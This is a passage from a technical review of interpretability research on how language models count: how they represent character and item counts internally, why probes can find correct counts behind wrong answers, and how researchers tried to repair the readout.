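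Two other findings are evidence against collapse as the main cause. Dai and Fan found that six open models were worse at counting one symbol among others than at counting a run of identical symbols. If long runs of identical tokens were the problem, mixing in other symbols should help, as it did in Barbero and colleagues' measurements of Gemma 7B, though in mixed lists the model must also pick out the right items. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* also found no sign that attention collapses over repeated tokens in Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. The theorem that a certain kind of model must eventually fail can still be true, but these models seem to fail earlier for another reason.

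The explanation that seems to fit best is that each model learned to count only up to a certain length. That limit would differ between models, could be sharp, and would depend on the format, since lists with commas are presumably much more common in training text than lists with section signs. Past the limit, a round number would be a reasonable guess. This remains a conjecture, because nobody outside the companies knows how many lists of each length and format their models were trained on. Each model could also have its own limit because its feed-forward part is too small to convert 1/c back to c beyond some length, as in Yehudai and colleagues' analysis, but that doesn't obviously explain why separators matter.

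None of these explanations accounts for the missing hundred. If a model stored the last two digits of a count separately from the number of hundreds, it could get the hundreds wrong and the last two digits right. The remainders that Guo and colleagues report show that a transformer can store a position in separate parts, but not that Gemini does. Skipping a block in its written reasoning would produce the same error.

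## How a count is stored inside the network

Wrong answers alone can't explain the missing hundreds, so researchers look for the running total in the model's vectors and try to change it. The most detailed study of this kind is about characters in a line of text, not items in a list. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to start a new line. (The study first appeared in October 2025.)

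### Deciding where to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so to predict their next token, a model has to learn when a line is full. It can't see the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so Haiku starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. They also rewrapped ordinary prose to 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually put the breaks in the right places.

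Each token's embedding already contains the token's length. Several attention heads (units that move information between positions) use these lengths to estimate the distance from the last line break. Each of these heads attends only to the newline token for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention left on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head converts this into characters at about four per token and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. For example, one head outputs an estimate of about 40 characters once it has stopped attending to the newline, and less if the tokens it reads are short.

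The newline works like the marker in the averaging example above, whose weight falls as the list grows. In a single head, the weight would soon change too little to be useful, but different heads cover different parts of the line, and their outputs add up. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97.

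Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the newline tokens. They transform the two quantities so that each count matches a slightly larger width. Each head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever the line's width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 because its output is similar in both cases, but several heads with different offsets between count and width together can.

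Finally, the model combines the space left with the length of the word it is likely to write next. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A simple version of this boundary ranks a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91 percent of the time.

### A curved line in six dimensions

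A linear probe could read the character count from Haiku's early layers with an R² of 0.985, which looks almost perfect. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to pick out the exact count from 1 to 150, the typical error was about 5 characters. Both can be true because R² compares the error with the spread of the counts:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the counts)

A high R² over a wide range is weak evidence that a model has an exact count. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, their variance is about 1,875. An R² of 0.985 leaves 1.5 percent of that variance unexplained, or about 28, so the typical error is the square root of 28, about 5.3 characters. On counts from 1 to 10, an error that large would be worse than always giving the average. Haiku's count does become more precise over the next few layers.

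A linear probe can also succeed when the counts don't lie along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count and found that the 150 averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation, and in the first three the curve looks like a spring. A probe can estimate the count fairly well by measuring how far along the spring's axis a point lies and ignoring the coils.

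The coils help keep neighbouring counts apart. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to distinguish or need very long vectors, and the model rescales its vectors between layers, which removes differences in length. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise, but it creates ripples in how similar the vectors are. The vector for a given count resembles those of its neighbours, points away from those of more distant counts, and slightly resembles some that are even further away.

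The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. A boundary head has to shift every count by a few characters before comparing it, which it can do by rotating the curve. If both quantities lay on a single straight line, the comparison would multiply one by the other, and the product would give no natural signal that the line is nearly full.

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed these dimensions from an early layer. This had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They then subtracted the average for the true count from the vectors near the end of the aluminum example and added the average for a different count. Altering only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line.

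In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar spring-shaped curve in Llama-3.1-8B, although the count was noisier, with an R² of 0.86 at best. Removing the three dimensions that contain the curve made the model much worse at placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to bring the curve closer to an ideal spring shape, without scoring its line breaks. The average miss fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

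But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved spring into the original model, the average miss fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must have changed something else that matters. Llama needs the spring to break lines well, but noise in the spring doesn't seem to explain most of its errors.

### Which errors this code predicts

Ten features can also describe Haiku's curve. A feature is a direction that an automated method picks out because it is active in a limited range of cases. In the aluminum example, one feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the model represents large counts less precisely than small ones.

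Gurnee and colleagues compare these features with place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. They also note that brains represent numbers in a similar way, with wider ranges for larger numbers. They acknowledge that the analogy isn't perfect, but it suggests what to look for in the errors. Human number perception roughly follows Weber's law, by which the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the quantity, so telling 100 dots from 120 is about as hard as telling 10 from 12.

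*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports similar compression in how language models represent numbers. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 11 are about ten times as far apart as 100 and 101. The paper also offers a reason why some earlier work with linear probes found a linear scale. A smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can work well there.

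A model with this kind of code should give counts that are slightly too high or too low, with larger errors at larger counts. It should not favour any particular wrong answer, and its accuracy should decline gradually. Llama's line-break errors match one of these predictions, because they were larger on wider lines. But Todd and colleagues point out that wide lines are probably also rarer in training text, which could have the same effect.

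The abrupt failures and hundred-item errors on long lists of identical items fit this account much less well. The ripples make a count slightly resemble some distant counts, which might allow errors of a fixed size, but there is no evidence that they cause the hundred-item errors. Haiku also only needs to count to about 150 characters to break lines, and an approximate count is often enough to tell whether a short word fits.

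### Predicting an error from the mechanism

Researchers usually start with wrong answers and try to infer the representation behind them. Gurnee and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with the attention heads that count characters. When they examined these heads on other kinds of text, they noticed that some attend to the string "@@" in git diffs, which are records of changes to code. There, "@@" marks a place the model might have to count from, much as a newline does in prose.

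This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary text. When Gurnee and colleagues put it into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to both "@@" and the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

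To test whether other odd pairs of characters would have the same effect as "@@", the researchers tried 180 of them in the same positions. Haiku had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this moderately but left the line break as the most likely next token. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly associated with code or used as separators, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The "@@" string also caused Haiku to misjudge which of two pieces of text was shorter.

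The researchers had a reason to expect this error before they saw it, which makes it better evidence for the mechanism than an error explained afterwards. Someone who didn't know the mechanism might reasonably have blamed the missing line break on how "@@" was tokenised. But most of the test used one prompt, and the test supports the role of these heads more than the rest of the account.

Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaking because it comes up often in training and models do it well, and they suspect that this is why the mechanism was so clear. A model that is poor at counting the r's in a word may not have such a clear mechanism for doing so.

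### A counter that passes from item to item

To count a list, a model needs the exact number of items, not an approximate number of characters. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied lists of one to nine items, mainly in Qwen2.5 7B and the version of it that also accepts images. They found the logit lens too noisy for numbers, so they built CountScope, which copies the vectors of one item, say the fourth apple in a list, into a separate prompt that contains a single placeholder and asks how many there are. If the model answers "four", the copied vectors contained that count.

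In lists of one repeated word, each item encoded its position in the count. CountScope gave the right number a probability of nearly 1 for the first seven items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. In lists of different words, the numbers became much less distinct after the fourth item. When Hasani and colleagues put the question after the list and set the final item's vectors to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.95. Most of the information about the total therefore seems to be in those vectors.

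Either the model keeps a running count or it adds up all the items at the end. To find out, Hasani and colleagues copied the last few items of one list over the first few items of another. Suppose they copy the last two apples from a list of five over the first two in a list of four. A model that recounts everything should still answer four. A model that continues from the previous item should answer

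5 + 4 − 2 = 7

because the two copied apples carry the counts 4 and 5, and the remaining two bring the total to 7. When the question came before the list, the model largely followed this prediction. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the predicted answer completely replaced the original one, the effect was 0.90 for two copied items, but only 0.23 for one. When the question came after the list, it was never above 0.16. The running count is therefore well supported only when the model knows in advance that it will have to count.

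The counter can also reset. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple encoded a count of 4 instead of 6. When only one other item interrupted the apples, the count continued. Resetting predicts an error in which a model asked for the total number of apples gives only the size of the last group. Researchers could test for this by changing how the apples are grouped while keeping their total the same.

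Separators also encode the count, sometimes more clearly than the items do. In a list such as "apple, apple, apple, apple", the third comma encodes the number 4, the position of the item after it. Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's vectors with those of the first comma and left the items unchanged. The probability of the correct answer fell by 0.75 on average in lists of one repeated word and by 0.97 in lists of different words. This could help explain why changing the separator has such a large effect on some models' counting capacity, although those models are different and were tested on much longer lists.

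Larger counts became readable only in deeper layers, with counts from 1 to 9 appearing in order between about layers 5 and 16 of the model's 28. Hasani and colleagues suggest that the number of layers limits how far a model can count. The limit can't be as simple as one item per layer, because the smallest open model that Dai and Fan examined has 24 layers and reliably counts to at least 28.

In images, much of the information about the count was in the background rather than the objects, especially when there was plenty of empty space. The counter also seemed to restart in separate regions of an image. Hasani and colleagues used this to improve the model's counting by drawing lines that divided each image into four parts, which raised accuracy on 10 to 20 objects from 10 to 50 percent.

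### Changing the count in longer lists

Dai and Fan looked for the count in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using lists of dozens of identical items. They trained linear probes on the vector at the final position of the prompt, just before the model answers. Because these vectors contain thousands of numbers and there were only a few dozen different counts, a probe could have fitted almost any set of labels. They therefore tested each probe on counts left out of its training data.

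A probe could read the count at all four depths tested, with an R² of 0.94 or more. In early layers, the probe's readings matched the true count 69 to 96 percent of the time when rounded to the nearest whole number. The readings became less exact towards the last layer.

They then changed the vector along the direction that the probe reads, so that the probe would read, for example, 40 for a list of 20. The model's answer stayed the same at nearly every depth in every model. Copying the whole final-layer vector from another list did transfer that list's answer (or its first token, if the answer had more than one), even when they set the direction that the probe reads back to its old value. The probe had found a count that the model didn't use at that position.

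By the last layers, the answer depends mainly on the directions the output head uses for number tokens. Dai and Fan found much the same when the models copied a number from the prompt or looked one up in a short list, so the models use these directions to output numbers in general, and the directions are not part of a counting mechanism.

Experiments on the items themselves were more informative. Dai and Fan changed the running count at every item in the later part of the list, so that each item's vector resembled one from a few places later or earlier. In another experiment, they replaced the vectors of a list's last 8 to 12 items with those from a second list, then added new items that the model hadn't seen in either run. If the model continues counting from the copied vectors, replacing the end of a list of 20 with the end of a list of 30 and adding five items should make it answer 35,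 although the prompt contains only 25 items.

| Model | Change in answer per item of shift | Transplants that gave the predicted count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.52 | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | 10 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 | 7 of 18 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.07 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.02 | Not reported |

A value of 1 in the middle column would mean that the answer moved by the same amount as the running count. In three models the answer moved part of the way, but only when the count was shifted at middle layers. In the other three it hardly moved. Dai and Fan shifted the count at only four depths, so they may have missed the layers where the last three models use it, or those models may use the count in some other form.

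The transplant results match Hasani and colleagues' finding that a model can continue from a copied count. When vectors were copied from the middle of the second list, the models usually continued from the count at that point, not from the list's total, which further supports the finding. In gpt-oss-20b, however, this required copying eight items, and copying one, two or four had no effect. Hasani and colleagues also found that copying a single item had little effect on further counting. A long list's running total therefore seems to be spread over several recent items.

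Beyond a model's counting capacity, the probes no longer found an exact count at any depth. In five of the six models, the reading from the earliest layer still rose with the true count, but at 0.3 to 0.5 times its earlier rate. The reading from the last layer fell in all six. The models seem to keep some information about the size of a long list but not its exact number. This differs from cases where a model represents the correct count internally but still gives the wrong answer.

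### What a probe can read and what a model uses

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself, even if the model's vectors don't represent the answer in any useful way. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's vectors. They then assigned each word a fixed random label and trained probes to predict those labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

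| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on parts of speech but differ on the random labels. The neural network can memorise almost anything, so its success with parts of speech is weak evidence about the vectors. As Barez and colleagues explain, low selectivity means that researchers can't tell what the probe has relied on. It doesn't prove that the information is absent.

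*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that this control is a much simpler kind of task than the real one, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random label is always the same. For counting, testing a probe on counts absent from its training data, as Dai and Fan did, avoids this problem, because a probe that has memorised a label for each count has no label for a new one.

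Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what probes can read in a vision transformer with what affects its answer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained theirs to count up to ten black rectangles, and it did so perfectly.

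In one experiment, researchers gave a model an image with two objects and a copy with one of them removed. They then copied the remaining object's vector from the two-object run into the one-object run. The object looked the same in both images, but copying its vector in the middle layers changed the model's answer from one to two. Linear probes could recover the total only poorly from these middle-layer vectors. In the final layers, probes could recover it with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying the vectors no longer affected the answer.

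The model also has an extra position that collects information from the whole image and produces the answer. Probes could decode the total from this position by the middle layers, but copying the vector changed the answer only when done in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still writing information to this position, so later layers overwrite the copied vector.

A probe can find a count where the model doesn't use it and miss information that the model does use. Researchers can also train a probe on the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they hadn't realised that the model represents line width and character count separately.

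Edits to a model's vectors also need controls. An edit may have no effect because the model has another copy of the count elsewhere or recomputes it in a later layer. An edit may also change the answer just by disturbing the model. Dai and Fan found that, on lists beyond Gemma 4 26B's counting capacity, a random change had a strong effect, while a change of the same size along the count directions had almost none.

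## When the correct count is inside but the answer is wrong

Four studies from 2026 argue that models often have the correct count internally even when they answer incorrectly. If so, these errors are readout failures, and teaching the models to count better wouldn't fix them. The studies cover open models of up to 72 billion parameters, which mostly had to answer in a single pass. The studies disagree about how the model loses the count before answering, and some of their results also fit a representation failure.

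### Different errors on the same lists

Ait Hou and colleagues made the widest comparison, giving seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. If the models failed because of a limit that all transformers share, their mistakes should have looked alike. In the table, the even–odd gap covers all five types of list, and the last two columns cover lists of common words.

| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Even–odd gap | Wrong answers that are too low | Most frequent wrong answers |
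|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | 36 points | 75% | 12, 13, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | 40 points | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | 39 points | 92% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | 10 points | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 38% | 46% | 24 points | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2-32B | 30% | 45% | 5 points | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | −24 points | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |

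Qwen 2.5-32B has the clearest preference for even numbers. It correctly counted all 20 lists of 10 common words, one of the 20 lists of 11, and 15 of the 20 lists of 12. It also did well at 14 items and badly at 13 and 15. In a separate test with 11 items, it answered 12 in 85 percent of cases. A steady loss of precision wouldn't produce this alternation.

Ait Hou and colleagues put Gemma 2-27B in the same group, as a model that replaces odd numbers with nearby even ones, but most of its even–odd gap comes from lists of 10 items. In their full results, averaged over the five types of list, Gemma was right on 62 percent of 10-item lists but on only 13 percent of 12-item lists and 14 percent of 14-item lists, barely better than its 8 to 10 percent on odd lengths. A preference for the number 10 would explain the gap about as well as a preference for even numbers.

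Llama's wrong answers were almost always too low, but it may also tend to answer 11 regardless of the true count. On lists of rare words, it was right 95 percent of the time when there were 11 items, compared with 30 percent for 10 items and 55 percent for 12. OLMo showed a similar pattern on random strings, where it was right 85 percent of the time for 11 items and no more than 35 percent for 10 or 12.

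All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 points, although a list of 15 random strings takes about four times as many tokens. The extra tokens didn't make these lists harder overall. As noted earlier, random strings are also easier to tell apart, which could mask some harm from the extra tokens.

### Preferred wrong answers

Some models give the same count for lists of many different lengths. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Sohan Venkatesh asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a space-separated list of ten apples. Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Llama 3.2-1B also answered 8 for lists of 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15 apples.

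The format affected some models' answers. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples corrected Llama 3.2-3B's answer but not Llama 3.2-1B's. The smaller model counted ten 1s and ten 0s correctly but answered 8 for ten copies of "cat", "the" or "X". Venkatesh ran each main prompt ten times, but the answers were identical, so they amount to one observation.

An older explanation for such preferences is that models lean towards answers that are common in text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from the fact that models learn by predicting the next word. When a model is unsure of an answer, it should therefore favour likely text, even if the task has only one correct answer. One can write the idea as

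strength of answer k = internal evidence for k × how common k is in text

If the evidence favours 29 over 30 by two to one, but 30 is four times as common in text, the model will answer 30. It would answer 29 if the evidence favoured 29 by ten to one. The preference for common numbers should therefore matter most when the evidence is weak, as it probably is for larger counts.

McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with lists of 1 to 100 characters or words, using 30 lists of each length. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appeared in a large collection of web text than with the number's size. When GPT-4 counted characters, the rank correlation was 0.88 with frequency and 0.76 with size. When it counted words, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.70.

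Small numbers are common and easy to count to, which makes these correlations hard to interpret. The researchers therefore compared numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours with those neighbours, keeping the average size the same in both groups. Both models were much more accurate on the common numbers. Changing the counted items from letters to emojis, or from common to rare words, mostly had small effects, and not always in the same direction. The frequency of the answer evidently matters more than the frequency of the items. However, lists of 30 may also be more common in training text than lists of 29, which would give a model more training examples of counting to 30.

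Reasoning seems to weaken the tendency without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview. The model often did much better than earlier ones, but on a simple letter-shifting cipher it correctly decoded 92 percent of the most likely sentences and 47 percent of the least likely ones. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was unlikely text. The follow-up didn't retest counting, and o1-preview is now more than two years old.

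The frequency of numbers in text could explain why some models answer 1 to most questions about letters, since most letters in a word occur once, and why served models often answer 100 for long lists. It is a weaker explanation for the lists of 3 to 15 items, where OLMo and Llama both answer 11 unusually often, although 11 is presumably no more common in text than 10 or 12. Ait Hou and colleagues measured how often each number appears in 50,000 documents from OLMo's training data. The frequencies correlated with the model's accuracy overall (0.66), but not for lists of eight or more items (−0.12), where most of the errors occur.

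The preferences also arise at different stages of training. Qwen 2.5-32B already had an even–odd gap of 47 points on common words before instruction training, which widened the gap to 77. OLMo's preferred number made up 7 percent of its wrong answers before instruction training, 17 percent after an intermediate stage and 28 percent in the final model. Ait Hou and colleagues searched the preference data used in OLMo's later training for an excess of that number and found none.

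As in the invented example of Model B, a preferred wrong answer could come from either kind of failure.

### Can a probe find the count behind a wrong answer?

All four studies trained probes that found the correct count inside the model when its answer was wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues used 520 lists of common words and read the count from each model's last layer. On the lists the models got wrong, the probes gave the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled labels were correct about 7 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common true count among a model's errors would have scored 11 to 26 percent.

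Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, wrote passages that mention cats and similar animals, then asked how many cats there were. When Qwen3-8B could choose only from the digits 1 to 9, it was right 13.7 percent of the time, little better than guessing, while a probe of the same model was right 98.7 percent of the time. Venkatesh's probes had an R² above 0.99 in most layers of Llama 3.2-1B. For lists of 3 to 15 items, that corresponds to a typical error below 0.4, so rounding would usually give the exact count.

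*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Ayan Datta and colleagues, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word, using 10,000 questions balanced across counts of 1, 2 and 3. The models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, but probes on the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers.

A probe could succeed on some of these tasks without finding a count, which weakens the evidence that the models have one. In the examples that Ait Hou and colleagues print, each common word is one token and the rest of the prompt stays the same, so a probe may have found the position of the last token instead of a count. Venkatesh's lists have the same problem. Shuffling the labels shows that a probe hasn't simply memorised its examples, but not whether it has found a count or a position.

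Ait Hou and colleagues also point out that the number of cases in which the probe was right and the model wrong is about what you would expect if their errors were independent. This could happen if the model computes the count and then loses it, or if it never uses the information the probe reads.

The researchers also trained a probe on lists of up to 10 items. It predicted about 9.9 for every longer list and was never right. When they left out only one length between 11 and 14, the probe recovered that length more than 70 percent of the time. The probe can therefore fill gaps within the range it has seen, but the quantity it reads doesn't continue in a straight line beyond that range. A curved code like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku could produce both results, whether it represented the number of items or the position of a token.

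Dai and Fan made the most direct check by mixing other symbols into their lists to vary the count and the length separately. They found that six other open models represent count and length along separate directions, which supports the idea of a real count. But their probes gave the exact count only 19 to 29 percent of the time and beat the model's own answers in only three of the six models. The probes came within one of the count 43 to 86 percent of the time. Picking out one symbol among others is a different task from counting every item, but the low exact scores suggest that list length may help the other probes considerably.

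Garcia's design is less prone to this problem because it varies passage length and the number of other animals independently of the number of cats. The probe also works at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses to answer. Of the four studies, this one probably has the best evidence that a model encodes a count and not just a length.

Datta and colleagues kept the words used for training and testing separate, so their probes couldn't memorise the answers. But related words such as "distribute" and "distribution" could be split between the two sets, and Itzhak and Levy had found that removing such words halved their spelling network's success. Longer words also tend to contain more copies of a letter, so word length could help the probes. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90 percent within single tokens in the early layers, above 80 percent at the end of the word and below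 80 percent at the end of the prompt. The model therefore seems to lose some of the information before it reaches the position that produces the answer, which looks partly like a representation failure.

Venkatesh's probes used only 13 prompts per model, one for each length from 3 to 15, although each vector contains thousands of numbers. He tested each length with a probe trained on the other 12. This prevents simple memorisation, but if the vectors change smoothly as the list grows, the vector for nine apples will lie roughly between those for eight and ten. A probe could then predict almost any quantity that grows with the prompt and get a high R².

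Another limitation of all these probes is that a trained probe can find the count even if the rest of the model has never learned to use it. *RepProbe* (2026) found the same gap between internal count and answer in models that count repeated actions in videos. It notes that its probe reads the same vector as the output head and is no more complex, so the head could in principle have read the count too. But the probe was trained on this one task, with 1,000 labelled clips, while the head has to serve every task the model performs.

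### Suppression, overwriting or misalignment

The studies give three explanations for how a model might lose a count it has computed. Datta and colleagues propose that the last layers suppress the correct answer. They used the logit lens to measure the probability of the model's wrong answer minus the probability of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers 1, the last layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30 percentage points. In Llama 3.2-3B, the increase was about 7 points.

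The researchers made these measurements only on questions the model got wrong, so the difference between the wrong and correct answers had to end above zero. An increase in the last layer doesn't show that the correct answer was ever ahead. The layer could be suppressing a correct count or supplying a familiar number because the evidence for any count is weak. Patching gave some independent support for suppression, since restoring one attention head in Qwen's last layer to its state from a correct run made the answer worse. The researchers found no head that specialises in carrying letter information to the answer, and they didn't test whether removing the suppressing parts would correct the model's answers.

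Venkatesh argues that a single feed-forward block overwrites the count. In Llama 3.2-1B, this block is in layer 14 of 16. For ten apples, the logit lens ranks 12 as the top number before the block and 8 right after it. The block helps produce the wrong answer.

In Llama 3.2-1B, however, the block replaces one wrong answer with another. The top number before the block was 12 for every list tested between 8 and 15 apples. In Llama 3.2-3B, the top number before the decisive block was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12, so it was correct only for the list of 10. The correct count could still be in the vector in a form that the logit lens doesn't show, and for ten apples, 10 stayed among Llama 3.2-1B's five highest-ranked candidates. But in these two models, the lens shows the block overwriting a leading correct answer only for ten apples in Llama 3.2-3B.

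Garcia blames misalignment between the direction that encodes the count and the output head. The head has one row of weights for each token, and the token's score is

score = length of row × length of vector × cosine of the angle between them

If a token's row is perpendicular to the count direction, the cosine is 0 and a change in the count doesn't affect the token's score. In Qwen3-8B, the average absolute cosine between the count direction and the rows for numbers was 0.016, and no layer exceeded 0.032. Garcia concludes that "the model knows the count" but can't express it.

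Near-perpendicular directions are normal in spaces this large. For two random directions in d dimensions, the average absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.012 for Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. The measured value is therefore what one would expect from unrelated directions. Garcia acknowledges this and offers a useful control. A probe for the model's predicted next token had a cosine of 0.115, while the count probe had 0.035 in the same comparison. Information that the model is about to output can evidently align with the output head much better than the count does.

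But the angle doesn't track the model's accuracy. When the passages used more varied and natural wording, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7 percent correctly, yet the average cosine was still only 0.015. In another experiment, training the digit rows on counting questions raised accuracy from 24.5 to 51.5 percent, while the cosine reached only 0.028. A nearly perpendicular angle therefore can't by itself explain the model's miscounts.

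An average angle may also be the wrong measure. Suppose the score for each digit k, when the true count is n, is

score(k) = kn − k²/2

The correct digit always scores highest. For a count of 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 4.5 and 4. The scores of larger digits only need to rise faster as the count grows, so each digit's row needs a slightly different tilt along the count direction. These tilts can be small if the count changes the vector a lot. The differences between digit rows would therefore be more informative than the average angle.

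The logit lens can help to separate these explanations. The correct number should rank first in a middle layer and fall behind later if it is suppressed or overwritten, but it should seldom rank first in any layer if the problem is misalignment. In Garcia's test of Qwen3-8B, the share of passages where the lens ranked the correct number first peaked at 41.6 percent in layer 26 and was 38.6 percent at the end. A drop of only 3 percentage points over the last ten layers fits misalignment better than late suppression, but it would also fit a model that seldom turned its evidence into an exact number.

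Ait Hou and colleagues found the clearest case of late suppression. For a list of 11 items, they supplied the first digit, 1, and looked at how the model chose the second. Qwen 2.5-32B gave 2 a probability of 0.885 and the correct 1 only 0.111, although the correct digit was ahead in the middle layers. The 1 could have been ahead there because the model had just read a 1, but the researchers also sampled errors on lists of 13 and 15 and found the same shift away from the correct digit in Qwen 2.5-14B and Gemma 2-27B. This is better evidence than a probe's success because it uses the model's own output head, with no extra training. They also found no clean separation between even and odd digits in Qwen's output head, so a simple bonus for even digits there probably doesn't explain its preference.

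### Trying to repair the answer

If a model represents the correct count internally but one of its components causes the wrong answer, changing that component should produce correct answers. Venkatesh tested this in both Llama models. He set the output of the suspected block to zero in the smaller model, and in the larger one he replaced it with the block's average output over lists of different words.

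| True count | Llama 3.2-1B, unchanged | Llama 3.2-1B, block removed | Llama 3.2-3B, block replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Removing the block never corrected Llama 3.2-1B and spoiled its one correct answer. Llama 3.2-3B did better, with answers that were right for three of the six lengths and off by one for the others. They tracked list length much more closely than a fixed answer of 14 would. Simply removing the same block worked less well, leaving the answer at 14 for lists of 10, 12 and 15. The larger model may therefore have had a roughly correct count that the block obscured, but six prompts are too few to be confident.

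Garcia retrained only the nine digit rows of Qwen3-8B's output head. When the model had to choose one of those digits, accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 percent. On three easier tasks (counting letters, adding small numbers and counting list items), the same retraining brought accuracy to 98 to 100 percent. These gains show that the final vector contains useful information that the original digit rows did not extract.

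The repaired model scored 0 percent when it could write freely. In a diagnostic test, it wrote no digit within the first eight tokens for any of the prompts. Garcia presents the repair as a way to locate the fault, not as a practical fix. In free writing, the unrepaired model scored 0.1, 7.2, 25.5 or 38.8 percent, depending on the prompt format, the length allowed and the set of questions. Some apparent counting errors therefore occur because the model doesn't begin its reply with a number.

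A larger repair did work in free writing. Garcia used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, to adjust how attention moves information between positions. Accuracy rose to an average of 83.1 percent across a mixture of counting and addition tasks. The training may have let the model use a count it already had, or it may have taught the model to count better. In a comparison with one random seed, training the feed-forward parts instead reached 96 percent on the cat passages, although the correct digit then ranked only about 3,400th on average under the logit lens. An intervention can therefore improve the answers without repairing the proposed fault.

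Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct these errors without further training by multiplying the output of one late feed-forward block by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its size. This corrected six of eight Qwen 2.5-32B errors in a first test. They then tested it on all of each model's errors on common-word lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, using half of the errors to choose the best layer and the other half to measure success. It corrected 20 percent of errors in Qwen 2.5-32B, 25 percent in Qwen 2.5-14B and 5.5 percent in Gemma 2-27B. An earlier test on eight selected Gemma errors had suggested about 69 percent, so results from a few selected examples can be very misleading.

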